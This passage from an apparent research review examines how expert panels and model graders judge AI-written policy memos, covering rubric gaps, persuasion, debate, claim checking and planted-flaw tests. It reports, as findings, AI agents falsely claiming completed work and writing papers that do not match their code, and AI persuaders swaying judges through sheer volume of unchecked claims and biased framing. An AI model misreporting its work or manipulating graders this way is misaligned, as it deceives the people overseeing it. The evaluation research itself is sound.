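The professors marked 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student. This suggests that the models made fewer serious mistakes, but the professors could only mark mistakes they noticed. If they caught half of the harmful answers by colleagues but only one in seven by models, perhaps because the models wrote more smoothly, the true rate would be about 24% for both. Nothing in the study suggests that detection rates differed that much, but it had no outside check on the answers the professors didn't mark as harmful.

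### Correct answers marked wrong

In physics, where such a check exists, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. The researchers first thought GPT-6 Astra had failed several of the problems, but after a closer look and discussions with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists corrected these errors, the model's answers were right in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

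This result can support either view. The specialists had not produced the right answers themselves, and in the first round of grading a model lost points for being better than the answer key. Yet the specialists recognized their mistakes once someone asked them to look again. They had good reason to look because each problem had a numerical answer, and two different numbers could not both be right.

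The same problem affects many older physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six of them. In the three tests drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 cases that graders had marked wrong and found the model at fault in only four. In the rest, the question or the official solution was faulty, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer, for example because it was written in a different but equivalent form.

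Checks like these can also miss undeserved passes. For four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they would not have rechecked a question where the model made the same mistake as the answer key. The audit was therefore much better at finding undeserved failures.

A policy panel rarely gets even this much warning of a mistake. Suppose the audit memo argues that a little-known exception in a federal statute protects the bill, and a grader who has never heard of the exception takes off three points. The memo may be right, but the grader has no conflicting calculation to prompt a second look. If the other graders haven't heard of the exception either, they will all agree on the deduction.

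### When persuasion passes for quality

Graders can also give a weak argument too much credit because it is persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change participants' minds about British policy questions in written conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more.

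The models' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of the strength of the model's arguments by about 12 points out of 100.

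Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also barely noticed inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only .05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were associated as strongly as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

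These participants were members of the public, not experts grading a memo. Their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody asked them to check facts. An expert should do better, but knowledge gave only modest protection from the models' advantage. That advantage was 5.4 points among participants who knew relatively more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew relatively less.

Checking also takes time. If a memo makes 37 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to check, a grader needs more than six hours. Lawyers in JudgmentBench made half of their comparisons in less than two minutes. A hurried grader will check a few claims and judge the rest by how convincing they sound, which favors a model that can produce any number of convincing-sounding claims.

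Graders can't check some claims from the text alone. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write 135 follow-ups to published or recent scientific papers, along with the code and logs behind them. In 68 submissions, the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work. In 90, the paper did not match the code. A grader who saw only the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing either problem. Likewise, if the audit memo says that its author compared the bill with the laws of twelve other states, a grader can't tell from the memo whether the comparison happened.

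### What rubrics written in advance missed

Lee and colleagues also tested how well rubrics predict experts' objections. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into detailed rubrics, which the scientists edited before seeing any AI-written paper. GPT-6 Astra then used the rubrics to grade 135 AI-written papers, none of which met all the conditions.

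As a check on the grading, the researchers sent the author of each original paper three anonymous follow-ups and asked three questions about each. They split the answers into separate points, then checked whether the rubric covered each point and whether the model grader had reached the same verdict. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Question for the scientist | Points raised | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the model grader agreed |
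|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near your original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubrics worked perfectly for judging whether a paper had achieved its goal. The rubric and model grader together reproduced fewer than half of the scientists' points on quality and impact. Many of the missing points were about how the paper made its argument. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarized earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric covered both motivation and engagement with the literature, but the model grader gave good marks for both because the paper discussed plenty of earlier work.

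A policy rubric could fail in the same way. A memo that describes financial audits for a page but never uses that material in its argument would still earn points for the criterion "Discusses experience with audits in other industries." An experienced reader would see that the page doesn't support the recommendation.

The result supports the idea that experts can recognize more than they can list in advance, but it doesn't show that they can judge work that is better than their own. The scientists were the leading authorities on the papers being extended, and the follow-ups fell short of their standards. The researchers also treated the scientists' criticisms as correct, so the test could not reveal flaws the scientists overlooked or good ideas they failed to appreciate. Each scientist judged alone, so the test also doesn't show whether another specialist would have raised the same points.

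### Three graders and one subtle flaw

A panel can agree on a wrong grade because its graders share training or tastes, or because each grader, judging independently, is likely to miss the same flaw.

Suppose the audit memo recommends exempting models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. Elsewhere, the bill counts each training run separately, so a developer could avoid the audit by splitting the training of one large model into several runs. A grader has to connect two distant passages to notice this, and each of three graders independently has a 20% chance of doing so.

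Any two graders both see the flaw 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both miss it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they agree 68% of the time. The chance that at least two of the three see it is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The majority therefore misses the flaw about 90% of the time, and does worse than a single grader, who misses it 80% of the time. More graders make the majority less accurate still:

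| Graders | Majority sees the flaw | At least one grader sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 7 | 3% | 79% |

With seven graders, somebody will usually have noticed the flaw, but the others will almost always outvote that person. Averaging the grades takes the objection into account, but one low grade among seven barely moves the mean. A panel can't accept every objection either. If each grader also had a 10% chance of seeing a flaw in a sound memo, at least one of the seven would object to 52% of sound memos.

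Correcting for chance would expose the problem in this example. Suppose half of a large set of memos contain such a flaw, and graders never report one that isn't there. Two graders would then agree on 84% of the memos, but their kappa would be only .11.

Kappa can't reveal a blind spot that all the graders share. Suppose they all trained in the same field and so see only the same 20% of the flaws. They would agree on every memo and have a kappa of 1, but they would miss 80% of the flaws. Adding graders with the same training would not help.

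In practice, a panel's members probably share some gaps in their knowledge but not all. Agreement figures alone can't show how many of these gaps they share.

### The most exposed parts of a policy analysis

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) concludes that legal tasks are easier to evaluate when people can identify the correct answer and observe the information it depends on. By this standard, the easiest parts of a memo to grade are its quotations, citations and statements of what a law says. A grader who couldn't write the memo can still look these up, though this takes time.

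Omissions are much harder for graders to catch. The audit memo might discuss three objections to the bill competently and leave out a fourth that would defeat it in court. A grader can't tell from the memo that the fourth exists. A rubric helps only if its author thought of the objection, and a model that wrote the strongest memo may well be able to generate objections that the author did not think of.

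Graders are also likely to miss flaws that arise when provisions interact, as the exemption and the definition of a training run do. Each passage can be correct by itself. These flaws matter especially in AI regulation, because developers with large legal budgets have a strong incentive to find loopholes the panel missed.

Graders can also misjudge predictions about a new rule's effects because they have no results to check them against. They may give a detailed, confident account of how developers will respond a higher grade than a cautious one, even if its details are guesses.

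Graders can make the opposite mistake with original recommendations and score them too low. King and Worthington list resistance to unorthodox findings and failure to detect major errors among the known problems of human peer review. A memo that recommends insuring developers against accidents instead of auditing them might be wrong, or it might be better than anything the panel has considered. Graders who know a lot about audits and little about insurance could give it a low score either way.

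## Ways to check advice that graders cannot judge alone

When a panel is likely to miss flaws in a policy memo, some methods can help its members find them. Others measure how much the panel missed, so that readers know how far to trust its grades. Researchers have tested most of these methods on essays, detective stories and scientific claims, not on policy analysis.

### Model graders

A model grader can read forty memos in minutes, and it may know of a statute that nobody on the panel has heard of. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research institute RAND, compared five ways of building one. They had five models grade school essays, biology answers, AI agents' attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. They then measured how far the grades were from experts' grades, as a percentage of the scale. These are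 the average errors for GPT-4.1:

| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| A model rewrites the rubric first | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| One listed item at a time | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Software tunes the instructions | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

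The simplest method did best overall, but some of the others were about as good on essays and biology. Some of the large errors look like malfunctions. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on harmful requests, probably because they gave nearly every response the same score. The comparison isn't evidence against task-specific rubrics, because every method started from the experts' own rubric.

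Dev and colleagues also recruited six people without relevant expertise, three to grade the essays and three to grade the biology answers. GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric had an error 3 points lower than theirs on essays, a statistically significant difference. On biology its error was 1.5 points lower, which was not significant. The biology gap was 5.3 points before an adjustment for differences between individual graders, so the estimate depends heavily on how the analysis treats three people. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-expert graders.

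School pupils wrote the essays, administrative assistants graded them, and a small model wrote the biology answers, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model can grade a memo that most experts couldn't have written. The model graders also had no web search. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer model graders that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. Such a grader could look up whether the audit memo's main precedent still stands.

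A model grader can correlate well with experts and still be wrong about the texts it passes. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test from late 2024 at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Models wrote plans for genetically engineering a petunia, and a model grader scored each plan ten times and reported the median. When experts checked a small sample of the plans it had passed, they downgraded more than 70%. The rubric required a plan to name the particular vector (the DNA that carries the new gene), but the model grader often accepted a generic one. Taking the median couldn't correct this, because most of the ten scores were probably too lenient. The model that graded the Polish exam judgments may have been too generous in a similar way. Newer models may follow rubrics more strictly, but having experts check a sample of passes is still a useful precaution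 that takes little effort.

Pencharz and colleagues also found that the grader wrongly gave low scores to valid approaches missing from the rubric. For policy memos, this may be the more serious error, because it penalizes the ideas a panel most needs help judging.

### Separating bias from noise

Suppose a person gives three memos 8, 7 and 6, and a model grader gives them 5, 4 and 3. The two would agree perfectly if we added three points to each of the model's grades, yet Krippendorff's alpha for the original grades is −.29, which looks like severe disagreement.

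The statistical framework by Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute is designed to find such patterns. It treats each grade as the result of several influences, which can be added up roughly like this:

tendency to score high = overall level + grader's leniency + writer's quality + grader's liking for that writer + easiness of the question + effect of length.

A computer estimates all of these at once, with a range of uncertainty for each. It also estimates the cutoffs between grades, because the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. In one of the paper's examples, alpha was below 0 and rose substantially once the researchers adjusted for each grader's leniency. The model graders had been consistently stricter than the people, but not erratic. The crossed design for lawyers and analysts used the same idea with simple averages.

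Researchers can also use the framework to check whether graders favor their own company. Suppose a grader built on company A's model scores A's memos two points above B's, while a grader built on B's model scores them equally. Either grader could be favoring its own company, and these scores alone can't show which. Human grades of the same memos would help if people have no preference between the two companies' styles.

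The paper uses only simulated data, so it shows how the framework works but not how large these biases are in practice. The framework also cannot distinguish a bias that every grader shares from a real difference in quality. If all of them give an extra point for confident prose, it will rate confident memos as better. Researchers can add a measure of how confident each memo's prose is to the equation, but that will only show that confident memos score higher, not whether they are better.

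### What a model learns from a panel

A model grader fitted to a panel has the same problem. Suppose a developer tries twenty model graders and keeps the one closest to the panel's average. If the panel gives long memos an extra point, that model probably will too. A model that correctly gave full marks for a little-known legal exception would match the panel less closely if the panel had marked the exception as a mistake. Fitting a model to the average of many graders can remove their random errors, so the model may be more consistent than any of them. But it can't learn from their grades to reward something none of them noticed.

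Attempts to remove a bias run into the same difficulty. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) includes a test on computer-written summaries in which people's scores had a correlation of about .79 with length. Correcting a model grader for length lowered its success rate at finding the summaries people had scored highest from 52% to 43%. The correction was a mistake if the longer summaries really were better, but it may have improved the grader if people had merely been impressed by length, and the human scores can't show which is true.

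Length may not be the main problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that style affected five model graders much more than the order of the answers did. Three of the five preferred longer answers, one preferred shorter ones and one was neutral. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that telling a model grader to ignore citation format and similar cues can reduce bias but also make the grader less able to tell a better answer from a worse one.

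It is easier to correct a pass rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends building a model grader's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. Suppose a model grader passes 90% of the memos experts would pass and 30% of those they would fail. If it passes 66% of a new batch, the share p that experts would pass satisfies

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.66,

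which gives p = 60%. This is an estimate of what the panel would have decided. It takes no account of memos the panel would have been wrong to pass.

### Critiques and debates

A written critique lets a grader assess an objection without having to think of it first. This seems to work well when the grader can check the critic's claims. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of legal requirements, with or without help from a model that cited the relevant documents. The help raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and significantly changed review time. Confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

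When graders can't check a critique, they may accept it anyway. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. At least one scientist wrote that several criticisms seemed reasonable but were outside the scientist's own expertise. Endorsements like that add little to the model's review.

A shared critique can also make graders agree for the wrong reason. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine learning paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper, the narrower spread could be chance, but it is what we'd expect if the critique had pulled everyone toward the same grade. Panel members should therefore record their own grades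 before they read a critique.

A critique is also one-sided. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them, so each model can strengthen its case by exposing the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead talked to a single model that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

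Debate's large advantage in this comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups started with different accuracy. The debate group started below 50%, so even a debate that left its judges guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 judges, too few to be sure that their 57.6% accuracy after the debate is better than guessing.

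The form of such help seems to affect whether it makes people overconfident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, a one-sided adviser raised confidence even among judges who stayed wrong. For judges with mainstream views, the increase was 20.0%, compared with 9.9% after a debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis.

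Debaters can also exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary jargon probably has a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for arguments that sway judges.

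Carro and colleagues found that panels did at least as well by voting separately as by discussing. After a debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. When groups discussed the debate, their members' accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). When weaker models judged in place of people, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance.

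A debate works well for deciding whether federal law overrides the audit bill, because one side will turn out to be closer to what courts decide. It works less well for deciding whether the committee should support the bill, because a judge may just choose the side whose priorities they prefer. It also doesn't help if neither model mentions the loophole that lets a developer split up a training run.

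### Checking a memo claim by claim

Specialists can also divide a memo into separate claims and check each one. A lawyer can check the claims about statutes and an economist the cost estimates, so nobody has to judge the whole memo. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), each extracted claim must follow from the text, the claims together must cover everything checkable, and each must keep its meaning when read alone. The checker then compares each claim with its source. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), for example, scores a claim 1 if the source fully supports it, 0 if the source partially supports it, and −1 if the source does not support it.

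We can't yet assume that models reliably check claims about policy research. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built for RAND in which models sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, including partial inaccuracy, unsupported assertion and conflicting opinion. The models tested were right 48% to 54% of the time. That is well above chance, but judging how poor it is requires knowing how often two policy experts would choose the same category. The results are preliminary, and the researchers recommend testing newer reasoning models. They also tried using models to write the claims, but the models struggled to produce complex ones and their output needed heavy correction.

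Human specialists have trouble too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had chosen themselves. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others, and had altered most of these to make them false. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from a series of stronger models, they judged 90.9% correctly.

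In the first of these rounds, when a specialist had been wrong and the model was right, the specialist switched to the right answer about 80% of the time. When the specialist had been right and the model was wrong, the model misled the specialist about 17% of the time. Both were wrong on 11% of the claims, and the review corrected none of them.

The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a memo with 37 factual claims would take about 16 hours. A panel will usually have to check only the claims that the memo's recommendations depend on.

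Even checking every claim would miss errors in the reasoning that connects them. Suppose the audit memo contains this argument: "A neighboring state requires audits. Developers there released as many models as before. Audits therefore do not slow development." The first two sentences may be true, but the third doesn't follow, because releases might have risen without the audits. A checker who sees each sentence separately has no reason to consider that possibility. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a system that is meant to avoid this problem by recording the logical and causal links between claims as well as the claims themselves.

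Dividing a text into claims can also change its meaning. If the memo says that audits "may delay some releases" and the list of claims says "audits delay releases", the checker is grading a claim the memo never made. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the score also depends on how finely the text is divided. One false claim is a quarter of the total if a paragraph is divided into four claims, but a tenth if it is divided into ten. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, found no criterion guaranteeing that a division preserves truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead readers who infer more from it than the evidence supports.

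Omissions are the largest gap, because they leave no claim to check.

### Testing the panel

Researchers can measure how much a panel misses by planting errors. They alter a memo so that it relies on an overturned precedent, for example, then count how many graders notice. They need to know only that the change made the memo worse, which is much easier than finding every flaw already in it. Huang and colleagues planted bad sourcing, faulty reasoning and claims that went further than the evidence. A policy study could also plant an omission by deleting the paragraph about the federal testing program.

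Researchers need to measure false alarms as well. In the main test set used by Huang and colleagues, 120 of the 143 claims with known answers contained planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right 84% of the time. Some of the specialists' improvement could therefore have come from growing more suspicious, though they also had better evidence. Separate accuracy figures for false and sound claims would show whether they had become better at telling the two apart.

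Graders may also notice an error without changing their grades. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model grader's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings when the assessment was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they changed when it was right. A panel study should therefore record whether graders mention a planted flaw and whether they lower their grades.

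The detection rate can help estimate how many genuine errors remain. If graders notice 60% of the planted citation errors and also find 12 genuine ones, there are probably about 20 genuine ones in total (12 / 0.6), of which about 8 remain unnoticed. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. If the models' own errors are subtler, the estimate will be too low.

Researchers could also construct the facts first. Roig (2025) built a test of AI systems by generating documents from known facts, so the right answers were fixed before anyone wrote the questions. For policy analysis, researchers could invent a state, with its own statutes, court decisions and budget, and commission memos about it. They would then know which legal claims were right and which provisions conflicted. However, invented law will be simpler than real law, and an invented legislature has no history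 from which to forecast a vote.

### Scoring forecasts against events

Events can show that a whole panel was wrong. If the audit memo gives the bill a 70% chance of passing, we can score the forecast after the vote. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. The memo scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails.

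One vote is weak evidence of which memo's forecast was better. Suppose a bill's true chance of passing is 70%, and one memo gives that figure while a rival gives 40%. If the bill fails, which happens 30% of the time, the rival scores 0.16 and looks much better, although its forecast was worse. With ten separate bills like this, the worse forecaster would still have the better average 15% of the time. With 40, that falls to about 1.5%. Bills in the same legislature often succeed or fail together, so in practice a reliable comparison would need more bills.

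Delay is the most obvious problem. A vote may take two years, a final court ruling longer, and the effects of audits on safety even longer. By then, nobody will be using the model that wrote the memo. Researchers can ask for forecasts of earlier events, such as whether a committee will amend the bill by June. They can also use past bills, as GPS-Bench does, but must then make sure the model hasn't already learned the result.

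Good advice can also make its own forecast look wrong. After a warning that a court will strike down the bill for obstructing a federal program, the committee may rewrite the bill. If the court then upholds the new version, the warning will look mistaken. The memo should therefore make the forecast conditional: "If the bill passes with its present wording, there is a 60% chance that a court will strike it down." If the wording changes, the forecast doesn't count. This is fair to the writer, but it means that forecasts are scored only when the committee didn't follow the advice. The advice in those cases may have been weak, so the scores could make the model look worse than it is.

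An experiment could measure the effect of advice more directly. Pencharz and colleagues call human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring AI assistance in science. In such a study, one group works on a task with a model's help while another has only the internet. Legislative staff could draft bills with or without an AI memo, and lawyers who didn't know which drafts had used the memo could look for loopholes. That would test whether the memo was useful, but experts would still have to judge the bills.

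### A study of 40 memos

The following design combines most of these methods. An experienced policy analyst and three different AI models each write a memo on each of ten questions about AI regulation, using the same word limit and format. For each question, they also give probabilities for the same four future events, with any conditions stated, so there are 40 events to score later.

Twelve experts grade the memos: four lawyers, four specialists in regulation and legislatures, and four technical experts on AI. In this crossed design, every expert reads all 40 memos and gives separate scores for the legal, practical and political analysis and for the memo as a whole.

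The experts form two groups of six, each with two people from each field. For each question, they first score the four memos without a rubric. One group then scores them again with a rubric while the other compares them in pairs, and the groups swap methods after five questions. Two outside experts independently write a rubric for each question, and each version goes to half of the group using rubrics. Scoring without a rubric first gives a baseline, though it may also pull the graders' later scores toward their first impressions.

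Eight of the memos, two by each writer, have two versions, one intact and one with a planted flaw. The flaws are two overturned precedents, two exaggerated findings, two deleted objections and two loopholes created by distant passages. Each expert sees four of the eight memos with the flaw and four without. Across the panel, that gives 48 chances to notice a flaw and 48 chances to object to the same passage when nothing is wrong with it. Grades for the altered versions don't count toward the writers' results.

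The experts know that each memo may come from a person or a model, but not which. They guess whether a person or a model wrote each one only after all the grading is finished. At least a month after the first round, each expert regrades six memos without seeing the earlier grades. Four are chosen at random to measure consistency. The other two are the ones on which that expert differed most from the others, and regrading them tests whether an outlying grade reflects a standard the expert holds. Grades on those two will tend to move toward the average by chance alone, so they should be reported separately.

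In a later round, the experts read a model's critique of each of the eight memos that have two versions, and may then revise their grades. The model receives no information about the planted flaws. Meanwhile, specialists outside the panel check the ten most important claims in each memo, and a second specialist repeats 80 of these checks.

| Work | Amount | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
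| Writing the analysts' memos | 10 | 12 hours | 120 |
| Writing rubrics | 20 | 4 hours | 80 |
| First round of grading | 480 | 45 minutes | 360 |
| Repeat grading | 72 | 45 minutes | 54 |
| Grading after a critique | 96 | 30 minutes | 48 |
| Checking claims | 480 | 25 minutes | 200 |
| Total | | | 862 |

At $150 an hour, the experts would cost about $129,000. Most of the time estimates are guesses, and a small pilot with two questions would improve them.

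Model graders can score the same memos for very little extra money. The researchers should use five of the questions to choose a model grader and its instructions, then test them on the other five. They should also compare the grader's scores with those of individual experts, not only with the panel's average.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers can turn rubric scores into choices. If an expert's rubric scores put memo A above memo B, that counts as a choice for A. They can then calculate how often two experts make the same choice without a rubric, with one, and in direct comparisons. The most important figures to publish are:

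| Figure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Every expert's scores, without names | Lets others recalculate everything else |
| ICC for one expert and for the average, before and after removing strictness | How many graders a panel needs |
| How often two experts choose the same memo, by method | Whether rubrics or comparisons increase agreement |
| Agreement between users of the two rubrics | How much depends on who wrote the rubric |
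| Change between first and repeat grades | How consistent each expert is |
| Planted flaws noticed, false alarms and the fall in grades | What the panel misses |
| The same figures after the critique | Whether help makes experts more accurate |
| Contested memos, with the reason for each split | Which questions the standard leaves open |
| Correct guesses about authors | Whether the blinding worked |
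| Claims with full, partial or no support | Whether well-graded memos are also accurate |
| Brier scores, as events occur | Whether well-graded memos also forecast well |

Forty memos would give a useful but imprecise estimate. If the ICC for a single expert with a rubric is .50, its 95% interval will run from about .36 to .64. The study could detect a large improvement from rubrics but would probably miss a small one.

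The two groups of six can also serve as two panels. Both score all 40 memos without a rubric, so researchers can see how often they rank the same memo first across the ten questions. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI advice on European business decisions, acknowledges that different evaluators would produce different numbers and that newer models are harder to add once the original experts are unavailable. A policy study could reduce this problem by keeping ten of its memos private and having every later panel grade them. If a new panel scores those ten memos a point lower on average, it is probably stricter, and researchers can adjust for that before concluding that newer models write worse advice.
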